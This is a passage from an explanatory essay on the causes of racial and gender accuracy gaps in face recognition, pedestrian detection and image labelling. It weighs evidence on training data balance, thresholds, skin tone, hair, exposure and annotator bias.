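This evidence is about gender, and the causes may differ for race, but changing a group's share of the training data seems to have a similar effect. In Gwilliam and colleagues' training sets of African and white people, raising the African share from zero to 25% improved accuracy on African faces by 8.3 points, while raising it from 25% to 50% added only 1.6. Balancing is therefore likely to help most where a group is almost absent, as Indian people were from several standard face collections.

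### The same pictures, trained differently

Models trained on the same pictures can have noticeably different accuracy gaps, so group shares don't fully determine the gap. Wang and Deng's training method sets a separate margin for each non-white group and adjusts it during training. A second program chooses the adjustments and earns a reward when that group's embeddings become as well separated as those of white people.

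Trained on BUPT-Balancedface with no margin for white faces, the method scored 94.30% on white faces and 94.45% on African faces. Ordinary softmax training on the same images left a gap of 2.76 points. Almost all the improvement was on African faces, and accuracy on white faces was no lower than under softmax.

However, this result depends on leaving out the margin for white faces. When white faces also had an ArcFace margin, accuracy rose to 96.27% for white people and 95.00% for African people, and a gap of 1.27 points returned. A developer would therefore have to choose between the smallest gap and the fewest errors for African people.

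Whether balancing helps can depend on the training method. In another comparison on gender, Albiero and colleagues deleted pictures of men from VGGFace2 until it had equal numbers of male and female images. Accuracy on African American women then rose from 70.1% to 84.8% with softmax, but fell from 86.7% to 82.8% with a method that uses margins, as ArcFace does.

Network design also affects the accuracy gap. *Rethinking Bias Mitigation* (Dooley et al., 2023) compared designs trained on the same face datasets, then used an automatic search to find designs and training settings that combined high accuracy with small gaps. The resulting models beat the standard ones on both measures. The search targeted accuracy gaps between perceived genders, but the models also had smaller racial gaps than the standard ones when tested on RFW.

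These results support Gebru's side of the PULSE dispute. A change of training method can shrink the gap that remains after balancing, without changing any pictures or labels, so that gap can't be treated as a measure of cultural norms. The results don't show that the data is harmless, though, because a better method may just make better use of poor data.

### Software from China

The country where a commercial developer works is a clue to what data its software was trained on. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, tested 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, taken from police, visa, immigration and border records. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) reports false matches, in which an algorithm judges two people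 to be one, separately from false non-matches, in which it judges one person to be two.

False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of ten to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. In good-quality application photographs, false matches were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. But a number of algorithms developed in China rarely produced false matches for East Asian faces.

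Under-representation is a natural explanation, since Chinese developers probably have more East Asian faces in their training data than developers elsewhere. The reversal is also good evidence against the idea that East Asian faces are inherently harder to tell apart. If they were, Chinese software should have struggled with them too.

The reversal is much weaker evidence about the effect of each group's share of the training data, because Chinese developers may also have used clearer or more varied photographs of East Asian people, such as identity portraits instead of celebrity pictures. They may also have tested mainly on East Asian faces and adjusted their training methods until those tests went well. Grother and colleagues didn't investigate causes, and the reversal appeared in only some of the Chinese algorithms. For most of the photographs, they had to use country of birth instead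 of race, and they limited that analysis to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

Cultural norms could have contributed to the accuracy gap, probably by influencing whose faces developers collect and which customers they test for. Both choices affect the supply of suitable pictures. Norms would not have contributed through demeaning labels, because the label in face recognition is a person's identity, which leaves annotators little room for social judgement.

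### How the match threshold changes the gap

A face recognition program gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and declares a match if the score reaches a threshold. Most operators use one threshold for everybody. If the program tends to give higher scores to photographs of two different people when both are from one group, that group will have more false matches. Soon after Apple introduced face unlocking in 2017, some Chinese iPhone users reported false matches that let other people open their phones.

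The choice of threshold also affects how large the disparity looks. Suppose scores for pairs of different people follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, but the average is 0 in Group A and 0.5 in Group B.

| Threshold | False matches per 100,000 pairs, Group A | False matches per 100,000 pairs, Group B | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,275 | 6,681 | 4,406 | 2.9 |
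| 3 | 135 | 621 | 486 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 3 | 23 | 20 | 7.3 |

The model is the same in each row. Raising the threshold removes nearly all the false matches in both groups, so the difference between the groups almost disappears, but the ratio more than doubles. A police force could accurately call the disparity tiny by citing the difference, while a critic could cite the ratio and accurately call it sevenfold. A higher threshold also causes more false non-matches, which inconvenience someone unlocking a phone but help someone using a false identity.

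Researchers can hide differences in false match rates by giving each group its own threshold, chosen to equalize those rates, and then comparing only the false non-matches. Grother and colleagues criticize academic studies for doing this, since real systems seldom use a separate threshold for each group. RFW's accuracy figures combine both kinds of error in one number, so a modest gap on RFW is compatible with a very large ratio of false matches between groups at a strict threshold.

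NIST's continuing tests of face recognition algorithms still show demographic disparities. The web page for these tests, *FRTE Demographics*, compares false match rates across five regions of birth, five age groups and both sexes, with each algorithm's threshold set so that three in 100,000 pairs of different people match overall. It lists under-representation in the training data as one possible cause of the differences, which occur even in good-quality pictures. It attributes false non-matches more to poor photography, such as underexposure of dark skin. In September, Singal (2026) reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the gaps had persisted in the latest results, although the ranking of the best algorithms had changed.

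In 2023, the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the live face recognition system used by the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. It found no statistically significant racial difference in false alarms at the recommended threshold of 0.6, but at lower thresholds Black people had significantly more false alarms. False alarms are rare at 0.6, which makes a real difference harder to detect.

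The laboratory later tested a different program, which British police use to search the photographs in their national database. In results the Home Office published in December 2025, searches at a low threshold returned a false match for 0.04% of white people, 4.0% of Asian people and 5.5% of Black people. The two British studies tested different software, so the threshold can't fully explain the difference between their results.

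In some investigations, police set no threshold, and the program returns a fixed number of candidates, perhaps 50, for every search. By NIST's definition, the false positive rate is then 100% for anyone who isn't in the database, whatever their race, so the statistics show no racial disparity. Avoiding a misidentification then depends on the officer who chooses among the candidates, and Grother and colleagues cite evidence that people often do this badly.

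In the 2019 tests, some highly accurate programs for searching databases showed no detectable racial difference in false matches, so a large disparity isn't inevitable. It is unknown whether their developers achieved this with better data or a better method.

### Image generators

The racial mix of training data more directly affects programs that generate faces. In *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, Maluleke and colleagues (2022) trained generators of the same type as StyleGAN on image collections with controlled racial mixes. The racial mix of the generated faces closely matched that of the training data. This supports LeCun's account of why PULSE so often produced white faces.

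Truncation, a common technique that improves the average picture by avoiding unusual outputs, ended the match and made the racial imbalance worse. Like the rule that turned cats into dogs in Jalal and colleagues' experiment, truncation favours what is already common.

The quality of the generated faces followed the racial shares in the training data less closely. The best-looking faces of a given race came from generators whose training data represented that race well, which fits the under-representation explanation. But human raters, whose judgments can't be checked against a correct answer, consistently preferred the generated pictures of white people to those of Black people. The training photographs of white people may have been better, or the raters may have applied their own norms about which faces look good or realistic.

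### How much do group shares explain?

In the public face recognition datasets, unequal racial shares probably account for a third to a half of the accuracy gap between white and African faces. This estimate comes from Wang and Deng's comparison of a training set that matches the world's racial shares with one that has equal shares, and it is rough because the two sets also differ in size. In their experiment with sets of the same size, reducing the white share from 70% to 40% removed 29% of the gap, though the shares were still unequal. Unequal shares would probably explain more of the gap for a model trained on almost no faces from a group, and less for one that already had a quarter of its data from that group.

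For commercial software, nobody outside the companies knows how much of the accuracy gap balanced data would remove. The Chinese results suggest that a developer's data and priorities can reverse a gap in false matches, but outsiders can't separate the effect of the number of faces from the effects of picture quality or training method. For image generators, each group's share of the training data largely explains which races appear but only partly explains how good the pictures look.

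Some of the remaining face recognition gap may come from photographs that differ between groups, or from a test that is harder for some groups. To find out, researchers have to alter the faces and photographs, starting with skin colour.

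## Is skin tone itself the cause, or something that goes with it?

A program that fails more often on people with dark skin isn't necessarily reacting to the colour. Skin tone goes together with other things that a camera records, such as hairstyle, make-up, the shape of the face and the quality of the lighting. Any of them could cause the errors, a problem that statisticians call confounding. Suppose a program misclassifies 20% of short-haired women and 5% of long-haired women, whatever their skin tone. If 70% of the darker-skinned women in a test have short hair, but only 30% of the lighter-skinned women do, the error rates are

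darker-skinned women: 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 5% = 15.5%

lighter-skinned women: 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 5% = 9.5%

The test shows a six-point gap by skin tone, but lightening or darkening every face in it would not change the results. A developer who responded by collecting more pictures of dark-skinned women with long hair would waste money.

### Comparing men of one race

Krishnapriya, Albiero and colleagues (2020) report in *Issues Related to Face Recognition Accuracy Varying Based on Race and Skin Tone* that two programs using one fixed threshold made more false matches on African Americans but more false non-matches on white people. This pattern counts against the simplest version of a claim often made in news reports, that face recognition gets worse as skin gets darker. If dark skin simply made faces harder to read, both kinds of error would probably rise together.

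To test skin tone directly, the researchers held race and gender constant by using only photographs of African American men from MORPH, a collection of police-style portraits. They compared two groups of photo pairs, with each pair showing two different men. Pairs in the first group had similarity scores just above a threshold that only one pair in 10,000 passes, so a program using that threshold would falsely match them. Pairs in the second group scored in the middle of the range, too low for a false match. Three observers rated the skin tone of each face from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). If darker skin caused false matches, the first group should have contained clearly more faces rated IV to VI.

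Type V was the most common skin tone rating among both the high-scoring and the middling pairs, followed by IV, VI and III, according to *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy*, a review by the same research groups. The results were similar for ArcFace and an older model trained on VGGFace2.

Uneven lighting could have spoiled the ratings, so the team repeated the test with corrected colours. Every MORPH portrait has a grey background that should look the same. Krishnapriya, King and Bowyer (2021), in *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments for Face Recognition Applications*, describe the correction, which multiplies each colour in a picture by

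119 / average value of that colour in the background

The correction can be large. Software first rated most of one African American man's 150 photographs as skin types I to III because bright reflections covered his face. After correction, it rated most of them as types III to V. But even after correction, high-scoring and mid-scoring pairs had much the same skin tones.

This is good evidence that darker skin doesn't greatly increase false matches among African American men. It is weaker evidence about the difference between Black and white people, because hardly any of the men had skin rated I or II. The ratings were also noisy, which can hide a small effect. In one round, all three observers agreed on only 36% of the faces from pairs with middling scores and 31% of those from high-scoring pairs. The test did not cover false non-matches.

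Skin tone did make some difference. Krishnapriya and colleagues note that pairs of men with the same skin tone were more common among the high-scoring pairs. The programs apparently use tone as one clue to identity, as they might use nose shape, without dark skin itself making them less accurate.

### Changing the skin in a photograph

A counterfactual image test can cover the whole range of skin tones because the researcher changes the tone. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* reports such a test by researchers at IBM, one of the companies that *Gender Shades* had audited. They rebuilt the parliamentary benchmark with 1,204 portraits and used it to test the version of IBM's gender classifier available in August 2018. The classifier correctly classified 82.5% of darker-skinned women and 98.5% of lighter-skinned women.

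The researchers then lightened the dark faces and darkened the light ones in two ways. The simpler method added or subtracted a fixed amount of brightness. The other adjusted the picture's distribution of brightness to match that of a person with a different skin tone. This looked more natural but took much longer to compute.

Changing skin tone altered few of the classifier's decisions. Among 212 darker-skinned women, the simple lightening corrected five errors and the more natural one corrected nine. Among 296 lighter-skinned women, the simple darkening caused no errors and the more natural one caused two. The researchers concluded that skin type has a minimal effect.

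"Minimal" is a little strong. Nine women are about 4% of the 212, and the accuracy gap was 16 percentage points, so on the more natural edit skin tone could account for up to a quarter of the gap. That edit also shifted the classifier's average score towards "female" by a small but statistically significant amount. Even so, most of the gap remained when skin colour changed.

The researchers next suspected hair, because 29 of the 33 darker-skinned women whom they counted as misclassified had short hair. The classifier was right about 75% of short-haired and 92% of long-haired women with darker skin. Short hair was also more common among the darker-skinned women, at 72% compared with 46%. But giving them the same mix of hair lengths as the lighter-skinned women would have raised their accuracy by only

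(0.72 − 0.46) × (92 − 75) = 4.4 percentage points

Classifiers given only the face, with the hair cropped out, still did 14 to 20 points worse on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned women. The researchers built these classifiers themselves because IBM's product couldn't accept pictures cropped this tightly.

The remaining factor was the face. The researchers took another classifier, which they had trained on celebrity portraits, and searched for the smallest part of each picture that was enough to produce the answer "female". That part usually included the lips, eyes and cheeks, often with visible make-up. The researchers suggested that the classifier had learned what women look like from celebrities who wear more make-up than most people. If so, both explanations of bias apply, because the training set had too few women without make-up, and this shortage came from a convention about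 how famous women should look in photographs.

### Artificial faces

The IBM team found it too difficult to edit hair convincingly in a real photograph. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) instead generated whole faces using the successor to the StyleGAN model behind PULSE, which turns a list of numbers into a face. They asked people to describe 5,000 generated faces, then used the answers to find which changes to the numbers altered skin tone, hair length or apparent gender while leaving the other two mostly alone.

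They then made 1,000 sets of eight related faces, one for each combination of light or dark skin, short or longer hair, and male or female appearance. Five people rated each attribute of each face, and the researchers used these ratings, rather than the generator's settings, as the correct answers. After removing unrealistic, ambiguous and young faces, they had 5,335 pictures.

They tested two gender classifiers, one trained on CelebA and one on FairFace. On a copy of the parliamentary benchmark, both did worst on darker-skinned women, as the commercial products had. On the artificial faces, skin tone had a negligible effect after controlling for other features. Hair length, age, make-up and facial hair all affected the error rate, and women with short hair were misclassified more often than women with longer hair.

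Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore think that hair length probably explains the apparent effect of skin tone in the parliamentary portraits. They found almost no lighter-skinned women with short hair in those portraits, while the IBM researchers found that 46% had short hair in their own copy, so the two teams probably defined short hair differently. Balakrishnan and colleagues recommend training on more short-haired women and long-haired men of all races. This would still be a remedy for under-representation, but of groups defined by hairstyle and gender instead of skin tone.

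The IBM researchers had found that the gap remained even when hair was excluded. The two results can both be true, because a classifier given images with hair may rely on it, while one given only the face has to rely on something else. The two teams also tested different classifiers. Both found that skin tone mattered much less than *Gender Shades* might suggest, but they studied gender classification, so their results may not hold for face recognition.

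### Did the edit change only the skin?

A counterfactual test is less reliable when editing one trait also changes others. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that their generator often added a beard when they lengthened a man's hair. That could explain why long hair didn't cause more errors on men, since the beard gave the classifier another clue. The generator also tended to add earrings when it turned a dark-skinned man into a woman. Nobody had rated the images for earrings, so the analysis couldn't adjust for them. If earrings helped the classifiers recognize dark-skinned women, they could have hidden a real effect of skin tone.

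The generator was also trained mostly on white faces. It could give a face darker skin, but it may rarely have produced the facial features and hairstyles that are common among women in Senegal or Rwanda. This matters little for measuring the effect of skin colour alone, but the test would not detect classification errors caused by those features.

Brightening a photograph on a computer also can't restore detail the camera failed to record. If a dark face is underexposed, its shadows may contain almost no detail, and adding 50 to every pixel makes the face lighter without adding any. The model would then still make the error, and the researcher might wrongly rule out skin tone when the error came from how the camera recorded dark skin.

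### How a camera can favour light skin

Photographic film and processing were calibrated for light skin long before computer vision. Lorna Roth's *Looking at Shirley, the Ultimate Norm* (2009) traces this history. Kodak supplied photo laboratories with reference cards that showed a white woman, and technicians adjusted their equipment until her skin looked right. The technicians called these Shirley cards, after an early model. Film that reproduced her skin well often showed little detail in dark skin. Roth reports that makers of chocolate and wooden furniture, whose brown products photographed badly, helped push Kodak to improve its film. Cards showing women of several races appeared only in the 1990s.

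Digital cameras tuned to light skin can introduce the same norm into a picture before anyone labels it. Because these pictures are used for both training and testing, learning curves could flatten before the gap closes, even if every label were correct.

Exposure can be uneven even in a controlled setting, as it is in MORPH. Wu, Albiero and colleagues (2022), in *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics*, measured average skin brightness in MORPH's 127,319 portraits on a scale from 0 to 255. It averaged 139 for African American men, 144 for African American women, 188 for white men and 191 for white women. Recognition generally worked best for all four groups when it was between about 160 and 205. About 60% of white people's portraits fell in that range, but only 24% of African American men's and 28% of African American women's.

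Training mainly on white faces may not be the only reason the programs work best in this range. Wu and colleagues also measured how much brightness varied across each face, which doesn't depend on any program's training. Variation was greatest at medium brightness. It was about 30% lower in very dark pictures and 21% to 27% lower in very bright ones, so very dark and very bright pictures contain less information about the face.

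They then counted ArcFace's false matches, using a threshold that gave white men a false match rate of one in 10,000. The table shows false matches per 100,000 pairs of different people.

| Brightness of both faces | White men | White women | African American men | African American women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 10 | 36 | 37 | 327 |
| Very dark | Too few pairs | Too few pairs | 46 | 519 |
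| Very bright | 26 | 101 | Too few pairs | Too few pairs |

Bad exposure increased false matches in every group with enough pairs to measure. But it can't explain most of the racial gap, because at medium brightness African American women still had 34 times as many false matches as white men, and African American men had nearly four times as many. "Medium" covered 70% of the pictures, so some difference in exposure remained, though probably not enough to produce such ratios. An earlier comparison, *Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race* (2019), also found that image quality differed between images of African American and white people but did not account for the difference in scores.

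The gap also depended on the program. Wu and colleagues tested a commercial program on the same medium-brightness pictures, and it made about a third as many false matches on African American men as on white men. They couldn't explain this because the company had not disclosed its training data.

Exposure seems to matter more for false non-matches, and it can harm white people. *Lights, Camera, Matching* (Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues, 2025) compared similarity scores for pairs of photographs of the same woman in MORPH. White women had lower scores than African American women, which makes false non-matches more likely. Many of the white women's photographs were so overexposed that large areas of skin were nearly white. When the researchers selected 1,000 pairs from each group in which the two photographs were almost equally bright, the gap between the groups' scores narrowed by 47%. Selecting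 pairs with a more varied mix of light and dark across the face narrowed it by up to 58%. The researchers selected existing photographs instead of taking new ones, so the selected women may have differed in other ways.

Skin tone itself had a clearer effect in a 2019 trial by Cynthia Cook and colleagues, who tested commercial face recognition systems on several hundred volunteers. They measured how much light each volunteer's skin reflected, using a grey background for comparison. According to Krishnapriya and colleagues' summary, the systems took longer to capture images of people with darker skin and gave lower similarity scores to two pictures of the same person when that person had darker skin. Skin reflectance predicted both problems better than race did.

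This doesn't contradict the MORPH test, which concerned false matches. A camera may take a poor picture of someone with dark skin, so that the program fails to recognize them but doesn't confuse them with others. Cook and colleagues also found that the problem depended on how the systems acquired their images, so skin tone alone doesn't determine it. For passport and police photographs, Wu and colleagues propose adjusting the lighting for each person.

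### Hair and beards

Customs also affect how much of a face shows in a photograph. Face recognition generally produces more false matches and false non-matches for women than for men. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* reviews experiments in which Albiero and colleagues used software to mark which pixels in each portrait showed the face instead of hair, neck or background. In MORPH, the face filled 25% to 45% of the picture for most women and 45% to 70% for most men, largely because women's hair more often covered their ears and the sides of their faces.

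The researchers equalized this information by blanking out the areas where women's faces were seldom visible in every picture, then pairing each woman's picture with a man's picture that showed nearly the same parts of the face. Women's false non-match rate became equal to men's or slightly lower among African American and white people, and the gap narrowed among Asian people. ArcFace's training data still contained far more men than women, so unequal shares in training can't have been the main cause of the gap. But the method also removed information from the men's pictures, so part of the improvement came from making the task harder for men.

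Women still had more false matches. ArcFace gave photographs of two different women more similar embeddings than photographs of two different men. The review goes too far in concluding from this that women's faces are inherently more similar, because the measure of similarity came from the program being tested. ArcFace had trained on about 60,000 men and 22,000 women, and may have learned less about what distinguishes one woman from another. In separate tests, balancing the width, height or proportions of men's and women's faces made no noticeable difference.

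These experiments concern gender, but hairstyles also differ between racial groups, and beards show how such differences can distort a racial comparison. In *Can the accuracy bias by facial hairstyle be reduced through balancing the training data?*, Ozturk, Wu and Bowyer (2024) found 5,000 men who each had at least 12 clean-shaven pictures and at least 12 with a beard or moustache. They trained ArcFace-like models on 12 pictures of each man plus a fixed set of pictures of 5,000 women, and varied only how many of the men's pictures showed facial hair.

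They measured accuracy by how well a model's scores separate pairs of the same person from pairs of different people:

d′ = (average same-person score − average different-person score) / typical spread of the scores

Higher values mean fewer errors. The table shows results on MORPH.

| Training pictures | Test pairs | African American men | White men |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clean-shaven | Both clean-shaven | 5.17 | 5.35 |
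| All clean-shaven | One with facial hair | 5.29 | 4.76 |
| All clean-shaven | Both with facial hair | 5.75 | 5.36 |
| Half with facial hair | Both clean-shaven | 5.18 | 5.34 |
| Half with facial hair | One with facial hair | 5.36 | 5.00 |
| Half with facial hair | Both with facial hair | 6.00 | 5.65 |

Balancing the training data helped most when both pictures showed facial hair, but large differences between hairstyles remained. A beard hides part of the face, and training on more bearded faces doesn't make that part visible. Models trained on up to 12 million images were more accurate overall but had wider gaps between hairstyles.

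Results were better for White men when both pictures showed them clean-shaven, but better for African American men when either picture showed facial hair. A test could therefore favour either race, depending on how many of the men had shaved.

### Detecting pedestrians

*Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) tested whether object detectors, which self-driving cars use to notice pedestrians, find people equally well whatever their skin tone. The study used BDD100K, a set of street scenes from New York and the San Francisco area, and sorted people who were large enough in the picture into lighter (Fitzpatrick I to III) and darker (IV to VI) groups.

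A detector draws a box around each person it finds. Researchers score the box by dividing the area it shares with the correct box by the total area the two boxes cover. The box counts as correct if this overlap is at least 50% on a loose test, or 75% on a strict one. Average precision combines how many people the detector finds with how many of its boxes are wrong.

| Detector and test | Lighter skin | Darker skin | Gap in points |
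|---|---|---|---|
| Eight detectors trained on everyday pictures, loose | 92.0% | 91.4% | 0.6 |
| The same, strict | 67.1% | 55.9% | 11.2 |
| The same, strict, without partly hidden people | 74.6% | 62.1% | 12.5 |
| One detector trained on street scenes, strict | 59.8% | 53.5% | 6.3 |
| The same, daytime only | 63.9% | 58.4% | 5.5 |
| The same, night only | 41.7% | 53.2% | −11.5 |
| The same, day and night, with triple weight on darker-skinned people in training | 63.4% | 58.3% | 5.1 |

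The detectors found darker-skinned pedestrians almost as reliably as lighter-skinned ones but drew less accurate boxes around them. This difference doesn't mean that a car would fail to detect one darker-skinned person in ten.

Neither crowding nor darkness explains the gap. It persisted when Wilson and colleagues excluded partly hidden pedestrians and when they looked only at daytime images. It reversed at night, but only 15 of the night-time pedestrians had darker skin.

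The last row shows a test of one form of under-representation. The training scenes contained 3.5 times as many lighter-skinned people as darker-skinned ones. Counting each darker-skinned person three times should correct most of the resulting emphasis on lighter-skinned people, though it adds no new people. Accuracy rose for both groups, but the gap between them shrank by only about one point, less than the variation between training runs.

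The sample of 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people is too small to settle much. Wilson and colleagues calculated that confirming a five-point gap would take about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people. But they saw the same pattern in many detectors and in the larger training set, which makes pure chance less likely.

Later tests gave mixed results. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) counted the pedestrians that eight detectors missed altogether. The miss rates for darker and lighter skin differed by only 0.44 percentage points on average, which fits the earlier result under the loose test. The miss rate for children was 20 percentage points higher than for adults.

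*Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) used the Monk scale and 1,000 images for each shade, and its detector still did better on people with lighter skin. The advantage appeared in well-lit scenes, while in dim light the detector did about equally well on both. If underexposure were the main cause, the gap should have been widest in dim light. But these studies all compared different people in different scenes, so clothing, background or distance from the camera could still explain the gaps.

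## How do labels and categories put norms into a classifier?

Annotators can usually agree on whether a street scene contains a pedestrian, but labels such as "angry", "bridegroom" and "loser" leave more room for judgement. Someone chooses the categories and writes instructions for the annotators, who decide which pictures belong in each. Engineers then train the classifier to reproduce those decisions and test it on other pictures labelled in the same way.

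Testing in this way can hide a norm that entered earlier, because a classifier that copies the annotators' double standard, as with the "untidy hair" labels, will score well. To find the bias, researchers need evidence that the annotators didn't supply.

### ImageNet's categories for people

ImageNet, first presented in 2009, holds about 14 million pictures in 21,841 categories and became the most influential training set in image recognition. Its creators took the categories from WordNet, a database of English words begun in the 1980s, and removed those that WordNet marked as offensive. They gathered candidate pictures from image search engines, and crowdworkers clicked on the ones that matched each category's definition. The workers had to do this even for words like "philanthropist", although a photograph can't show whether someone gives money away.

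Crawford and Paglen's *Excavating AI* (2019) drew attention to ImageNet's categories for people, which covered race, nationality, occupation, character and morals, and included many slurs. A picture of a child in sunglasses was labelled "failure, loser", and one of a woman asleep in an aeroplane seat was labelled "snob". Crawford and Paglen argue that politics enters a training set at three levels: the overall scheme, the individual categories, and the pairing of each picture with a label. To show the consequences, they trained ImageNet Roulette, a program that applied the labels to photographs users uploaded.

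ImageNet Roulette shows the effects such categories can have, but not how ordinary classifiers behave, because Crawford and Paglen trained it only on ImageNet's categories for people. Most researchers used a subset of 1,000 ImageNet categories, only three of which describe people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player.

In *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019), Yang, Qinami and colleagues, who included some of ImageNet's creators, audited all 2,832 of ImageNet's categories for people. Twelve graduate students judged 1,593 of the categories unsafe. The team classed 1,081 of the remaining 1,239 as too hard to picture, which left 158 categories and about 134,000 of the original 1.18 million images.

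The students had to flag as "unsafe" any label that might offend someone if misapplied, so the 1,593 unsafe categories include "orphan" and "Zen Buddhist" as well as slurs. Crowdworkers rated how easily each remaining word brought an image to mind, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy), and Yang and colleagues set the cut-off for a visual word at 4. These ratings are an imperfect test of what a photograph can show. "Daughter" scored 5.0, although nothing visible separates daughters from other women. A word may also be easy to picture because people share a stereotype. "Bridegroom" scored 5.0 too, and Yang and colleagues call the imagery it brings to mind highly culturally biased.

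They also trained a classifier on 143 of the categories the students judged safe. It correctly labeled 63.8% of the test pictures in the easily pictured categories and 53.0% in the others. Random guessing would be right less than 1% of the time, so the classifier did well even on categories that are supposedly hard to picture. One reason is that search engines return the most distinctive pictures. A search for "Bahamian" tends to find people in traditional costume. A classifier could learn to detect the costume, score well on test pictures from the same search, and then fail to recognize most Bahamians.

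ImageNet also under-represents people with dark skin. Across the 139 safe and easily pictured categories with enough images to analyse, an average of 6.2% of skin-colour annotations were "dark", but the share was 66.4% for rappers and 34.5% for basketball players. A developer could therefore raise the overall share of dark-skinned people by adding more pictures of rappers, which would strengthen the stereotype. Yang and colleagues instead proposed a tool that removes pictures of over-represented groups within each category. The tool could balance skin colour in 117 categories, since the others had too few pictures of some group.

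### The same smile with different labels

Even a reasonable category can put a norm into a classifier if annotators apply it unevenly. Psychologists have found that observers tend to see women as happier than men when both smile equally. But if annotators label more women than men "happy", the women in the dataset may be smiling more.

Chen and Joo (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition*, separated these possibilities by comparing faces with the same muscle movements. Psychologists define a happy expression by two movements, raised cheeks and raised corners of the lips. Unbiased labels should then satisfy

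P("happy" | movements, man) = P("happy" | movements, woman)

Chen and Joo detected the movements with software called OpenFace. They first checked it against 24,600 pictures that trained experts had coded, and it was about equally accurate for men and women. The table shows how often faces with both movements had the label "happy".

| Collection | Source of pictures | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
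| KDEF | Laboratory | 83.8% | 77.1% |
| CFD | Laboratory | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| ExpW | Web | 80.1% | 87.0% |
| RAF-DB | Web | 80.8% | 90.5% |
| AffectNet, labelled by people | Web | 77.8% | 86.0% |
| AffectNet, labelled by a model | Web | 90.7% | 93.4% |

The differences in the web collections were all statistically significant, and those in the much smaller laboratory collections were not. Chen and Joo think this is because experts vet laboratory pictures, while untrained workers label web pictures. The last row shows a norm passing from people to a machine, because a model trained on AffectNet's human labels was then used to label about 540,000 more faces.

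The pattern was reversed for anger. Among AffectNet faces with a lowered brow, people labelled 28.7% of the men and 11.2% of the women "angry". This comparison is weaker, because anger involves four muscle movements and Chen and Joo had enough data to hold only one constant at a time.

They then trained a classifier on ExpW and tested it on laboratory portraits in which 36.3% of both the men and the women were happy. It labelled 39.2% of the women and 33.4% of the men "happy". If they had tested it against ExpW's own labels, much of this gap could have been scored as correct. When they changed enough training labels that men and women with the same facial movements were labelled "happy" at equal rates, the gap fell from 5.7 percentage points to 0.5. This is one of the most direct relabelling tests in the field, but the second training set also had equal numbers of men and women for each combination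 of movements, so relabelling may not account for the whole drop.

Another experiment left the labels alone and added a penalty during training:

penalty = max(0, d(same)² − d(different)² + margin)

Here d(same) is the distance between the embeddings of two faces with the same movements, and d(different) is the distance between those of two faces with different movements. The penalty pushes the classifier to group faces by muscle movements, regardless of gender. Adding it left 11% of the original gap. Four existing methods, many of them designed for skewed image collections, left between 49% and 129%, though results varied a lot between runs. So methods built to correct skewed data didn't fully remove bias from the labels.

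All of these results are about gender. Chen and Joo tested race only for the label "happy" and found no consistent pattern. Among faces with both movements, people labelled Black faces "happy" slightly more often than white faces in all three web collections, but the model that labelled the rest of AffectNet labelled white faces "happy" more often. The test had limited power because white people dominated most of the collections. Chen and Joo had also checked whether OpenFace was equally accurate by gender, but not by race. They didn't test anger by race, although a stereotype of Black men as threatening would be most likely to appear there.

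### Emotion scores for basketball players

*Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (Lauren Rhue, 2018) examines anger and race in the output of finished products. Rhue ran the official portraits of 400 professional basketball players through emotion-reading services from Face++ and Microsoft, according to Privacy International's *Emotion-reading facial recognition displays racial bias*. In an article for The Conversation, *Emotion-reading tech fails the racial bias test*, Rhue reports that Face++ rated Black faces twice as angry as white faces on average, and that Microsoft's service rated them three times as contemptuous. Both gaps remained after Rhue matched players by how much they smiled.

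Face++ scored Black players as angrier at every degree of smiling. Microsoft's racial gap appeared when expressions were ambiguous and vanished as smiles widened. Microsoft's pattern would fit a stereotype in the labels, because annotators may rely more on assumptions when a face is hard to read. It would also fit under-representation, since a model trained on few Black faces would be least reliable on the hardest ones. Face++'s gap is harder to explain by ambiguity, because it persisted when players were clearly smiling.

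Rhue could not inspect either company's training labels, and so could show a racial gap in the scores but not its source. Chen and Joo could examine labels but found no consistent racial gap in the one expression they tested. The missing study would compare "angry" labels for Black and white faces with the same muscle movements, then retrain a classifier on corrected labels.

### Human captions and machine captions

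Annotators have more freedom when they write captions than when they assign categories, because they choose what to mention. COCO is a widely used collection of everyday photographs, each with five captions by crowdworkers. In *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) had workers record the apparent gender and skin colour of 28,315 people in 15,762 COCO images. They classed 61.0% of the people as lighter-skinned and 8.1% as darker-skinned, and left the rest unclassified. Darker-skinned women were the main subject of only 226 images.

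Caption writers treated white people as the default. Zhao and colleagues estimate that they mentioned race for 0.54% of people who appeared Black and 0.03% of people who appeared white, an 18-fold difference. When they did call someone white, they also mentioned a person of another race about a quarter of the time. Adding more photographs of Black people would not change this habit. Some captions also contained racial slurs.

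Other differences could come from the pictures themselves, because COCO shows darker-skinned people more often outdoors and further from the centre of the frame. Zhao and colleagues masked out the people, paired each picture of a darker-skinned person with the most similar picture of a lighter-skinned person, and kept the closest 40% of pairs, which left 876 images. A classifier given only the masked pictures couldn't tell the two groups apart. They then tested whether the captions still differed.

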